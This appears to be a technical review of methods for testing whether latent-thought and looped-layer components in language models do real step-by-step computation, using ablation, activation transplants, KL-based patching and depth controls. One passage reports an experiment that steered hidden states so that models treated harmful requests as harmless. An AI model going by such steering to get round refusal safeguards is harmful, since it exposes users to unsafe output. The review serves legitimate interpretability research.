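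They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which each copy represents its belief as a count for each possible answer and adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads. A copy with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it reads five answers that are each right with probability 0.6, it will have, on average, 9 counts for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, which is still a belief of 0.6. In this model, discussion changes individual beliefs but does not improve them on average.

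The result depends on the assumption that the copies only count answers. A copy that checked an argument and found a mistake would violate this assumption, and a deliberation component is supposed to add that behaviour. The theorem therefore describes debate without deliberation, and the experiments suggest that the debates between these small models were close to that.

### The item-level rescue test

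Average accuracy cannot show whether a component strengthens the fast pass's favourite answers or corrects them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines a rescue as replacing a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression as replacing a right majority answer with a wrong one. If the fast pass's majority answer is right on 600 of 1,000 problems, a component with 110 rescues and 10 regressions and one with 250 rescues and 150 regressions both score 70%.

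Brauer and colleagues' two-fact addition task shows the same pattern. DeepSeek's net gain from filler was only about three points, but counting filler turned 9% of the answers from wrong to right. Many other answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong.

A tester can run the rescue test in five steps:

1. Find the fast pass's favourite answer to each problem, using the matched baseline so that the effect of extra training does not count as a rescue.

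2. Select the problems where the favourite is wrong, and drop any that fail for lack of a fact. In two-fact addition, the model should know both atomic numbers when asked for each alone.

3. Confirm the failures on fresh samples. If the fast pass is right 60% of the time on a problem, a vote of five still fails 31.7% of the time. A second vote would then appear to rescue 68.3% of those failures by luck alone. Reading the answer probabilities directly avoids this when the answer is one token.

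4. Sort the remaining problems by how close the right answer came. Where it was a close second, a tiny shift in probability is enough for a rescue. Problems where it was no more probable than many wrong guesses are better evidence.

5. Run the component and every cheap baseline on the same problems, and count rescues and regressions for each. The component's rescues matter only to the extent that they exceed what filler, a repeated prompt or a vote achieves.

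The number of possible answers affects how many failures a component can rescue without solving the problem. With two options, a component that always contradicted the fast pass would rescue every failure, and only its regressions would show what it was doing. With eight options, random changes would rescue one failure in seven on average. On the A₅ word problem, which has 60 possible answers, they would rescue one in 59.

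A component that passes this comparison may still not be using a longer chain of steps, because its extra weights could hold a better shortcut. But if it solves no more of the problems the base model fails than filler tokens, repeated prompts or voting do, its higher average score probably comes from strengthening answers that the fast pass already favoured.

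## Removing, replacing and transplanting the component's states

Comparing scores doesn't show what happens inside the component. To find out whether an answer depends on a latent thought, a tester has to change that thought and see whether the answer changes. Most published interventions use Coconut and CODI on GSM8K arithmetic and the graph task.

The table lists the interventions from the crudest to the most precise.

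| Intervention | If the answers change | If they stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every thought | The trained system needs those positions | It can manage without them, though it may use them when they are there |
| Stop after a few thoughts | The later thoughts affect the answer | The later thoughts are unnecessary |
| Replace a thought with zeros, noise or an average | The answer needs what the thought held, or the strange new state disrupted the model | The answer does not need what the thought held |
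| Transplant a thought from another problem | If the new answer fits the other problem, the thought carries information that shapes the answer | The thought lacks that information, or the model gets it elsewhere |

### Removing every thought

The table lists the results Aswal and colleagues got when they removed the thoughts from four versions of GPT-2 small.

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
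|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with a mixed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut and CODI both need their thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task. Of the 1,319 arithmetic test problems, Coconut solved 391 only with its thoughts and 21 only without them.

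Coconut's arithmetic score falls to 7.7%, but a GPT-2 trained to answer directly scores 16.5%, so part of the fall comes from Coconut adapting to the thoughts during training.

On a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the pause tokens from the pause-token control cut arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. Removing Coconut's thoughts cut it slightly less, from 33.2% to 12.1%. Pause tokens feed nothing back into the model, so a large fall in accuracy is not evidence that a model passes a calculation from one thought to the next.

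A fairer comparison uses a model trained to answer both with and without thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained models to answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts, with the same weights and training data for all three modes. The table gives the latent mode's lead over the direct mode in percentage points. PrOntoQA is a logic task like the graph task, but with fewer distracting paths.

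| Model | Arithmetic | PrOntoQA | Graph task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI on GPT-2 | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CODI on Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the advantage of latent reasoning on the two logic tasks probably comes from the training, not from the extra computation at test time. On arithmetic, when they trained the models separately, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1% and a direct-answer model scored 16.8%. This 16-point lead disappeared when the models shared weights.

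Coconut's thoughts may still have helped with arithmetic when it was trained separately, because sharing the weights seems to have weakened the latent mode. The latent mode was 8.5 points behind written reasoning when trained separately and 19.2 points behind with shared weights. The direct mode went from about 25 points behind written reasoning to about 19. If written reasoning scored about the same in both experiments, most of the latent mode's lost lead over the direct mode came from worse latent answers and the rest from better direct ones.

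### When removal changes the method

The mixed-curriculum version of Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. It solved 184 problems only without them and 74 only with them, but this does not necessarily mean that the thoughts were harmful.

The training recipe suggests another explanation. The mixed version drew 30% of its training updates from stages other than the current one. If those included the opening stage, the model kept training on fully written reasoning until the end. A prompt with no latent thoughts looks like the prompts from that stage, so the model may well respond by writing out its steps.

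Its score without thoughts, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning, which fits this explanation. But this is still an inference from the recipe and the scores, and reading the text the model generates would settle it. If the model writes out its steps, the intervention compared latent reasoning with written reasoning, not with an ordinary fast pass.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the mixed version scored 51.7% with its thoughts and 49.4% without them. Written reasoning scored 53.3% and standard Coconut 33.2%. The mixed version may have written out its steps both with and without the thoughts, in which case removing them would have tested very little.

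A tester can detect written reasoning steps by counting the tokens the model generates before its answer, and can prevent them by supplying the answer's opening words. The same precautions apply to CODI, which was trained on written and latent reasoning together.

### Stopping early

Early stopping keeps the first few thoughts and removes the rest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends the latent stage after zero to five thoughts, then compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. For each problem, they recorded the first match, which is the smallest number of thoughts that gives the same answer as the full run, and the stable match, which is the smallest number from which the answer stays the same.

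Suppose the full run answers 34, and stopping after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 thoughts gives 36, 34, 36, 34, 34 and 34. The answer first matches the full run's after one thought, but an early match can be luck, so it matters that the answer stays at 34 only from the third thought onward.

On PrOntoQA and the graph task, the latent models rarely needed any thoughts to reach a stable answer, while models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, every model needed some of its reasoning, but the latent models needed a smaller share than those with written reasoning.

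The graph result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Coconut's thoughts perform a breadth-first search. If the model gives the same answer without any thoughts, it does not need them to find that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model might still search while it reads the prompt, or during the thoughts when they are present.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also stopped Coconut and CODI early, on GPT-2, Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They recorded the earliest step at which each model gave the correct answer, then plotted the share of problems solved at or before each step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, this share rose quickly and levelled off within a few steps. On GSM8K it often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth step.

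That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A problem counts as solved once the answer is right at any stopping point, even if it is wrong after later thoughts, so the curve can never fall. A system that guessed afresh at each of six stopping points, with a 30% chance of being right each time, would appear to have solved 88% of the problems by the end. Plotting the accuracy at each stopping point avoids this, because that curve can fall if later thoughts make the answers worse.

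Stopping the component early, like removing it, can change how the model solves the problem. Stopping Coconut after two thoughts recreates a training stage in which it wrote out the remaining steps, so the tester should again check whether the model answers immediately or writes out steps first.

### Replacing thoughts with zeros, averages or noise

Replacement keeps all positions and changes only what they hold. Li and colleagues replaced one latent thought at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute the later thoughts, and counted how many final answers changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10–20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, the figure was mostly below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

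The effect also varied from step to step, in several cases peaking in the middle, so the six thoughts don't seem to be interchangeable. The modest rates may understate how much each thought contributes, because the model may recover information about the problem from the prompt or the other thoughts.

The model probably never received an all-zero thought in training, so a changed answer may reflect a reaction to a strange input rather than the loss of useful information. Aswal and colleagues raise the same concern about interventions generally. Differences between steps are somewhat safer to interpret than the overall rate, because all the steps received the same strange vector.

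Aswal and colleagues also tried a gentler replacement, in which they replaced each thought with the average thought at that step over the training problems. This keeps what is typical of the step and removes what is specific to the problem. On arithmetic with GPT-2, it did more damage than any of their other replacements. The opposite change, which removed the average pattern of each step and kept the rest, did the least damage. So the useful part of the thoughts on arithmetic seems to be specific to each problem.

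They also added random noise, as large as the usual differences between steps, to the real thoughts. Accuracy held up on both tasks. GPT-2 therefore tolerates some disturbance, so it is less likely that the average lowered accuracy just because it was slightly unfamiliar. The control is imperfect because the average of many thoughts can be unlike any real one.

A fall in accuracy after replacing a component's states is not enough to show that the original states were helping. When Aswal and colleagues deleted the pause tokens from the pause-token model, it did just as well on the graph task, so it did not need the states at those positions. But its accuracy fell when they kept the tokens and replaced the problem-specific part of those states. The model still had to process the replacement states, and bad ones could cause errors.

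### Measuring a transplant

A transplant replaces a thought with a real one from another problem, so the new state is at least one that the model produces in ordinary use. Aswal and colleagues ran each test in three passes:

1. The clean run processes a problem normally.
2. The corrupted run processes a partner problem with a different answer.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but with the hidden state at one or more positions copied from the clean run.

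They then measured how far the output probabilities of each later run were from those of the clean run. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(clean ‖ other) = Σ p_clean(w) × ln(p_clean(w) / p_other(w))

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. Aswal and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of the answer, leaving out fixed openings such as "The answer is:". The indirect effect of the copied state is

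indirect effect = 1 − D(clean ‖ patched) / D(clean ‖ corrupted)

A value of 1 means the copied state fully restored the clean output, and 0 means it restored nothing. A negative value means copying the state moved the output further from the clean output.

Suppose the clean problem is (9 + 8) × 2, with the answer 34, and the partner problem is (9 + 6) × 2, with the answer 30. The table shows two possible results of copying a latent thought from the clean run.

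| Run | Probability of 34 | Probability of 30 | All other answers | Divergence from clean | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 | – |
| Strong patch | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Weaker patch | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

For the strong patch, the indirect effect is 1 − 0.27 / 2.46 = 0.89, and the output changes to 34. The weaker patch has an indirect effect of 0.65, but the most probable answer is still 30. The divergence falls steeply once the clean answer regains some probability, so a patch can have a high indirect effect without changing any answers. A tester should also report how often the answer changes.

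### What the transplants restored

Aswal and colleagues copied single thoughts, all the thoughts together, and the whole prompt. The indirect effects below are for GPT-2, at the layer where the copy worked best. They are approximate because they are calculated from average divergences.

| Model and task | Whole prompt copied | All thoughts copied |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.69 |
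| CODI, arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause-as-thought, arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Coconut, graph task | 0.90 | 0.07 |

On arithmetic, copying Coconut's thoughts from one problem into a run on another shifted the output towards the original problem. Copying only the first thought gave an indirect effect of about 0.38, and copying only the last gave about 0.07. Changing an early thought also affects the later ones, which may explain part of the difference.

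Coconut's thoughts therefore carry information that influences the answer. However, that information could be a copy of the question, since a thought that held 9, 8 and 2 would restore 34 just as well as one that held the intermediate result 17. Pause-as-thought also reached 0.43 with no feedback between its positions, so successful transfer is not evidence of step-by-step calculation.

Different problems would separate these possibilities. The tester could take a thought from (10 + 7) × 3, whose answer is 51, and put it into the run for (9 + 6) × 2. If the thought carries the whole question or its answer, the output should move towards 51. If it carries only the intermediate result 17, the model should double that and answer 34, which is not the answer to either problem. Random damage would be unlikely to produce 34 consistently.

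On the graph task, copying the thoughts restored almost nothing. This helps interpret the removal result, which could mean either that Coconut doesn't use its thoughts or that it normally uses them but switches to a backup circuit when they are gone. Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often have several circuits for the same behaviour. A transplant leaves thoughts in place, so a switch is less likely. The near-zero result therefore makes it more likely that Coconut hardly uses its thoughts on this task.

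The transplant test may still understate the thoughts' influence, because the two problems can use different category names. A thought that meant "the second of the two options" would then refer to the wrong name in the partner problem. When Aswal and colleagues patched only the output of the attention layers, instead of the whole hidden state, they did find small effects from the thoughts.

The arithmetic result was also weaker on Llama-3.2-1B. Copying all of Coconut's thoughts gave an indirect effect of only about 0.2, although removing them cut accuracy by 21 points. That model seems to depend more on having the thought positions than on what they contain. These differences are a reason to run both interventions and to be careful about applying GPT-2 results to other models.

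### Removing or amplifying the influential directions

A latent thought in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and most of them may have little to do with the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore looked for the directions to which the answer was most sensitive. For each thought, they computed the gradient of the loss, which measures how a tiny change in each dimension would affect the model's error. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept enough of the main directions to account for 95% of the gradients' total energy.

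They then rescaled the part of the thought that lay in those directions:

new thought = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

Here h is the original thought and the columns of B are the influential directions. Setting α to 0 removes the part of h along these directions, 1 leaves h unchanged, and 10 makes that part ten times as large. The control used the same scaling on an equal number of random directions.

| Model, on arithmetic | Average number of directions | Original accuracy | Influential directions removed | Random directions removed |
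|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| Coconut with a mixed curriculum | 122 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 142 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

For Coconut, removing about a sixth of the directions did nearly as much damage as removing the thoughts altogether. The random control makes it unlikely that the damage came only from losing dimensions.

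The mixed-curriculum model scored 9.9% with damaged thoughts and 39.1% with no thoughts. One would expect this if the model answers from its thoughts when it has them and writes out its steps when it doesn't. Its thoughts therefore strongly affected its answers even though it did better without them, which a test of dependence alone would have missed.

On the graph task, removing the influential directions from Coconut's latent thoughts left its accuracy at 98.0%. But multiplying the thoughts' components along those directions by 100 changed 34.4% of the answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are used to varying degrees, because even thoughts that seem unused can influence the answer.

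A hundredfold amplification shows only that the thoughts can affect the answer. At their ordinary size, they may have almost no effect. Amplification can also break the model. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions tenfold changed 79.9% of Coconut's answers, more than the 65.7% changed by amplifying the influential directions by the same factor. In the mixed-curriculum model on the graph task, tenfold amplification of random directions changed every answer. At that size, the test mainly measures how badly a model handles states that never occurred in training.

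### Steering and swapping in larger models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on PrOntoQA and gave it five latent thoughts. Then they tried to steer its behaviour by changing either those thoughts or the tokens of its written reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When a model received a harmful request, they made the smallest change to its hidden states that would make the probe classify the request as harmless. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's response had changed as intended.

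| Model | Written reasoning steered | Latent thoughts steered | All tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

The contrast between written and latent reasoning is large only for the two Llama models. The results were more consistent in a second experiment, where the goal was to make the models sound happier. Steering the written reasoning produced the intended tone in 47% to 100% of responses, depending on the model, while steering the latent thoughts produced it in at most 18%.

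Zhang and colleagues also swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Written: accuracy | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
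| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping in a latent thought from an unrelated question hardly affected accuracy, so these models were not solving MMLU questions in their latent thoughts. The swap still changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so the thoughts had some influence. Accuracy hardly changed because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

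Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders and that the base model probably does the reasoning. That seems right for these models on these tasks, but it goes too far as a conclusion about Coconut in general, because the models learned to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that such thoughts are rarely necessary. Training of that kind does little to make a model store useful information in its latent thoughts, and even less to make it store general knowledge or a judgement about whether a request is harmful.

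The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. Written reasoning often states the answer outright, so swapping it can give the model a wrong answer to copy. It also usually takes up many more positions than five latent thoughts, so steering can be applied in more places.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models would take shortcuts. They made some answer options correct more often than others in multiple-choice questions, and they placed a passage full of material about the expected answer before open questions. They report that Coconut consistently relied on these cues. But this is evidence about the whole system, and the base model could have followed the cues before the first latent thought began. To attribute the shortcut to the latent thoughts, a tester would have to remove or swap them and see whether Coconut's reliance on the cues changes.

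### A transplant that redirects the answer

Cheng and Zhang provide the best evidence so far that latent thoughts can carry a calculation forward. Their very small, four-layer models learned a version of the graph task from scratch. The two latent versions each have six thoughts and learned without any written steps. The full-latent version, which resembles Coconut, can attend to the prompt while it answers, whereas the bottleneck version must answer from its six thoughts alone.

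For this test, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of questions that differ in just two links. Suppose one chain leads from the start to candidate A in eight links, and a separate chain leads to candidate B. Swapping the destinations of the fourth link in each chain makes the start lead to B. The names, the question and the number of links at every point stay the same, so these pairs avoid mismatched category names.

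They then took a latent thought from one version of a question and put it into the run for the other version. They kept the prompt and the earlier thoughts unchanged and had the model recompute the later thoughts. They measured how often the answer switched to the other candidate.

If the model follows the chain step by step, a change to a later link should first affect a later thought. For instance, if each thought covered two links, a change to the seventh link could not affect any thought before the fourth. A model that only passed along a copy of the prompt, or a guess from the first pass, would not show this delay.

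The bottleneck model clearly showed the predicted pattern on eight-link questions. When the fourth link differed, transplanting a thought at the most effective step raised the share of redirected answers by 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent model and absent in a pause-token model.

The bottleneck model also kept its accuracy when Cheng and Zhang gave it five or seven thoughts instead of the usual six. This suggests that it doesn't need one thought per link. It also solves questions with up to 12 links, more links than it has thoughts, so it is very unlikely to use a separate thought for each. Cheng and Zhang describe the procedure as a soft loop, in which a single thought can cover more than one link.

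Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the network that run this loop. The model has 16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks that could be involved. They replaced these components with their average outputs, one after another, for as long as the model's choices stayed nearly the same, which left eight components. On new questions, this reduced circuit agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight, which is little better than chance with two candidates. The reduced circuit also preserved the transplant effect, with a peak increase of 63.9 points.

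One attention head in the last layer appears to use the current position to find a matching link, then retrieve the category that link leads to. Cheng and Zhang found that changing the category a link starts from affected the answer mainly through the head's keys, while changing the category it leads to affected the answer mainly through the head's values. A feed-forward network in the same layer helps put the retrieved category into the next thought.

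In another test, Cheng and Zhang replaced the head's query, which represents where the search currently is, with one from a search along the other chain. This reduced the model's preference for the right candidate. Changing the candidates' keys as if the candidates had swapped places in the graph also reduced it. When they made both changes together, the preference recovered. This should happen if the head matches queries to keys, since the two changes are consistent with each other. It is especially hard to explain as damage, because two disruptions should not normally cancel out.

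This is close to the evidence needed to show that a component runs an identifiable procedure. Cheng and Zhang worked out what effects the interventions should have under a step-by-step search, and the results largely matched. Their direct-answer model relies on the number of links pointing at each candidate, so it seems to solve the same questions in a different way.

The result from the pause-token control deserves less weight. In that model, the input at every thinking position is the same trained vector for every problem, and later positions never use the last layer's output. Transplanting either that input or that output would change nothing, so the lack of an effect may follow from the model's design. A more informative control would transplant the keys and values stored at the pause positions, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler tokens.

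The architecture also contributes to the bottleneck model's positive result. The model's answers have to depend on its thoughts because they have no other source, although the architecture doesn't force deeper links to take effect later. Coconut can still read the prompt, and on the graph task it seems to rely on the prompt instead of its thoughts. The full-latent model learned the same task as the bottleneck model with the same number of layers and thoughts, but it could look back, and it showed the step-by-step pattern less clearly. Therefore, if the base model offers an easier route to the answer, a tester can't assume that a component uses the procedure it is capable of learning.

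## Testing whether repeated layers do new work on each pass

A looped model does its extra computation at the ordinary token positions, so it has no separate latent thoughts to remove or transplant. The simplest test is to run it with fewer loops and see how much worse its predictions get. Even if every missing loop makes them worse, some loops may not be doing new work, because the loss can rise for other reasons.

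### Why plotting quality against loops misleads

Removing loops changes three things at once. The model computes fewer steps in series, which is what the tester wants to measure. The block also writes to the hidden state fewer times, so the state may end up smaller or in a different range. And the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, receives a state unlike those it was trained on.

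Suppose a model always ran eight loops in training. After one loop, its hidden state might already hold the right answer, but in a form the output layer reads badly. A tester would then measure a high loss and wrongly credit the other seven loops with finding an answer they only reformatted.

Adding loops can also mislead a tester. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small looped models to answer at loop 32. In one version, all the answers were right at loop 32, but only 61% were still right at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Someone who looked only at loop 64 would conclude that the models had never learned the task.

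### The Depth Control Protocol

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, propose a set of controls for separating these effects, which they call the Depth Control Protocol. They developed it mainly on Sona, their own mathematics model with 542.8 million parameters. Sona runs 16 ordinary layers once, then a reasoning block A four times, then a second reasoning block B four times. That makes eight block applications:

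A₁ A₂ A₃ A₄ B₅ B₆ B₇ B₈

Block A uses the same weights on every pass, but it also receives a step index, a learned vector that marks the current pass. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) explains that some looped models include a step index because a block with shared weights otherwise has no direct indication of which step it is on.

Each control runs a different selection of the eight applications, depending on a number k.

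| Control | What runs | With k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The first k applications | A₁ |
| Repeat | The first k, then the k-th again until there are eight | A₁ eight times |
| Suffix | The last k applications | B₈ |
| Temperature | The same as prefix, with the output's confidence refitted | A₁, refitted |

The temperature control divides the scores z of all tokens by a single number T before the softmax:

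p(token) = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the order of its choices. If the best-fitting T is far from 1, the output layer is badly calibrated for the states it receives.

Dau and colleagues measured the loss on 200 held-out mathematics documents. The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct next token), measured in nats, and lower is better. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned version of Sona.

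| k | Prefix | Prefix, refitted | Fitted T | Suffix | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6426 | 2.2566 | 1.45 | 2.4405 | 1.9595 |
| 2 | 2.4197 | 2.0453 | 1.48 | 1.9376 | 1.9492 |
| 4 | 2.1178 | 1.8533 | 1.43 | 2.3579 | 1.9987 |
| 8 | 1.2173 | 1.1967 | 0.91 | 1.2173 | 1.2173 |

The prefix column is the usual plot of quality against loops, and it looks like strong evidence for depth. Between one application and eight, the loss falls by 1.4251 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 7% to about 30%. With Q for the loss, Dau and colleagues split this fall into three terms:

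block applications = Q_prefix(1) − Q_repeat(1) = 0.6831
distinct iterations = Q_repeat(1) − Q_repeat(4) = −0.0392
second block = Q_repeat(4) − Q_repeat(8) = 0.7812

The terms add up to 1.4251. (The last term is 0.7814 when calculated from the rounded losses in the table.) Dau and colleagues conclude that 47.9% of the apparent benefit of depth comes from the number of times a block runs, 54.8% from adding block B, and nothing measurable from additional distinct iterations of block A.

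Refitting the temperature T as a control gives a separate estimate that overlaps with these three terms. After refitting, the gap between one application and eight is 1.0599 nats, so about a quarter of the original gap came from poor calibration. The fitted T was near 1.45 at every reduced depth and close to 1 at the depth used in training.

This problem also occurs in ordinary transformers. When Dau and colleagues kept only the first four of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the fitted temperature T on general text rose from 1.03 to 1.91. A tester who reads answers from the middle layers of a base model should therefore refit the temperature there too.

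The suffix control is harder to interpret. Four applications of block B did worse than two, so the loss doesn't depend simply on the number of applications. But block B never started from the output of the ordinary layers in training, so these runs also gave it a kind of input it hadn't been trained on.

### What the repeat control repeats

The term for distinct iterations is close to zero. Its meaning depends on whether the software runs block A again on the state that block A has just updated, or adds the first update again without recomputing it.

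Dau and colleagues' equations describe the first option. Each step is h_{t+1} = f(h_t), where f is the shared block, so the block takes its own previous output as input. Their treatment of Huginn supports this reading. They say the three-part split is undefined for Huginn, which has a single looped core, because running the core k times is the same as repeating it.

The same reasoning applies inside Sona's block A. The two runs that define the term for distinct iterations are:

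repeat(1) = A₁ A₁ A₁ A₁ A₁ A₁ A₁ A₁
repeat(4) = A₁ A₂ A₃ A₄ A₄ A₄ A₄ A₄

Both runs apply the same weights eight times in series, each time to the latest state. They appear to differ only in the step index. If the index had advanced normally in both, the runs would have been identical, but their losses differ. The −0.0392 nats therefore measure the effect of giving the block the later step indices instead of repeating the first. The step index seems to make little difference in Sona's block A, but this is not evidence that the later loops are redundant. Anyone who reuses the protocol should check this reading against the released code.

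A model that does new work on every loop could get the same near-zero result. Suppose a model follows one link per loop, going from 3 to 11, then 6, 2 and 9. If its block needs no step index, applying the block four times exactly as in the first loop still leads to 9, because each application starts from the item the last one reached. Zhou and colleagues' models have no step index, so the repeat control would be identical to the normal run and the term for distinct iterations would be exactly zero, even though the models compute a new result on each loop.

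The 0.6831-nat gain also shouldn't be credited to block applications rather than depth, as Dau and colleagues do. The seven extra applications of block A are seven more serial steps, and any of them could compute something new. Some of the gain does come from the output layer, since refitting the temperature after one application lowers the loss from 2.6426 to 2.2566, more than half of the way to the repeated run's 1.9595. The other 0.297 nats could be new computation or a mismatch that a single temperature cannot correct. Even with the temperature refitted at each depth, the loss falls by 0.40 nats between one and four applications of block A.

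Dau and colleagues also compared the block's updates and found that the fourth was nearly orthogonal to the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.06. They suggest that the loops compute different things that the output layer does not use. But repeat(1) also runs the block on a changing state, so its updates may be just as varied. Measuring those updates would show whether the low similarity needs explaining.

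The protocol was tested on three models whose calibration could be predicted from how they were trained, and all three matched the predictions. One model always trained with eight applications of the repeated layers, another with one to eight, and the third with five to eight, which indicated the depths at which the output layer would be miscalibrated. None of the three was known to do new work on later loops, so the test did not check the repeat control. A small model trained to follow links would be a suitable check, because the tester knows the result of every step.

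### Replaying a stored update

A better control would keep the number of writes to the hidden state but remove the serial computation. The tester runs the block once, stores the change it makes, and adds that change again on every later loop:

u = f(h₀) − h₀
state after t loops = h₀ + t × u

Here h₀ is the state before the first loop. In the example with links, the model would write 11 four times and answer 11 instead of 9. If a model did just as well with replayed updates, its later loops would probably only be strengthening the first one. If it did worse, its answers might depend on work done in the later loops.

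The result could also be worse because adding the same vector eight times pushed the hidden state far outside its usual range, which would damage the output whatever the later loops normally do. The tester should therefore scale each copy of the vector to the size of the real update at that loop, and refit the temperature. Replaying updates from a different problem would also help, since they have a realistic size and direction but the wrong content.

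A further version keeps all the step indices. It computes every loop's update from the starting state and adds them together:

final state = h₀ + Σ (f(h₀, t) − h₀)

The sum runs over the loops t. This uses the same number of block applications as the normal run, but none of them uses another's result. If the normal run still does better on problems with many steps, and the scaled controls rule out ordinary damage as the cause, running the loops in sequence probably helps. The Depth Control Protocol includes neither kind of replay.

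### How training changes the curve

Sona is a weak basis for judging looping in general. Dau and colleagues describe it as substantially undertrained, and it solves fewer than 10% of the problems on the benchmarks it targets. They also ran the repeat control on two other checkpoints from the same training history. The share for distinct iterations ranged from −2.8% to +0.5%, so even its sign was inconsistent.

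They then trained Sona for another 1,000 steps, varying the number of applications at random between one and eight. The share of the gap due to poor calibration fell from 29.9% to 5.1%. In a control given the same extra training but always using eight applications, it fell only to 27.3%.

The gap between one application and eight also shrank, from 1.3955 to 0.1224 nats. The smaller gap is more convincing evidence than the repeat control that Sona's later passes add little on ordinary mathematical text, because the output layer had now been trained to predict from every depth. But the gap shrank partly because the full model's loss rose from 1.4421 to 1.5797. One application of the retrained model was still 0.26 nats worse than eight applications of the original.

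In an earlier attempt at this training, Dau and colleagues varied the number of loops separately within each block, so the model always used both blocks. This didn't fix the calibration problem, because the prefix tests with k up to 4 use only block A, a setup that never occurred in training. Training at varied depths makes a loop-count curve easier to interpret only if it includes the depths being tested.

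Huginn, which was trained with a random number of loops, behaved very differently. Its loss fell from 2.9942 with one loop to 1.1528 with 32, and its fitted temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. About 95% of the improvement came in the first eight loops, and the loss barely changed after the sixteenth. Its updates shrank from loop to loop, and small disturbances that Dau and colleagues added to its hidden state faded, whereas in Sona they grew.

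Huginn clearly improves with looping and then levels off. A steady temperature rules out the simplest problem with the output layer, but not every kind of mismatch. The curve fits both a model that refines one guess over eight loops and one that takes eight successive steps.

### When Ouro and Huginn settle on a token

Another approach is to read the model's prediction after every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues defined a token's decision iteration as the first loop after which the model's top choice for it never changes. They found that 76 to 89% of generated tokens settled in the first loop in four versions of Ouro, plus Parcae and Rec-OLMo, a looped model made from an ordinary one.

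They also report that 73 to 88% of the total change in these models' output probabilities comes after the decision iteration. This adds little to the first result, because if a token settles in the first loop, all the change measured between loops must come after the decision.

The more important difficulty is that the amount of computation in a loop varies between models. The table shows how many layers each model runs in its first loop, including any layers before and after the looped block.

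| Model | Layers through the first loop | When top choices settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four versions | 24 or 48 | Mostly in loop 1 |
| Parcae | 24 | Mostly in loop 1 |
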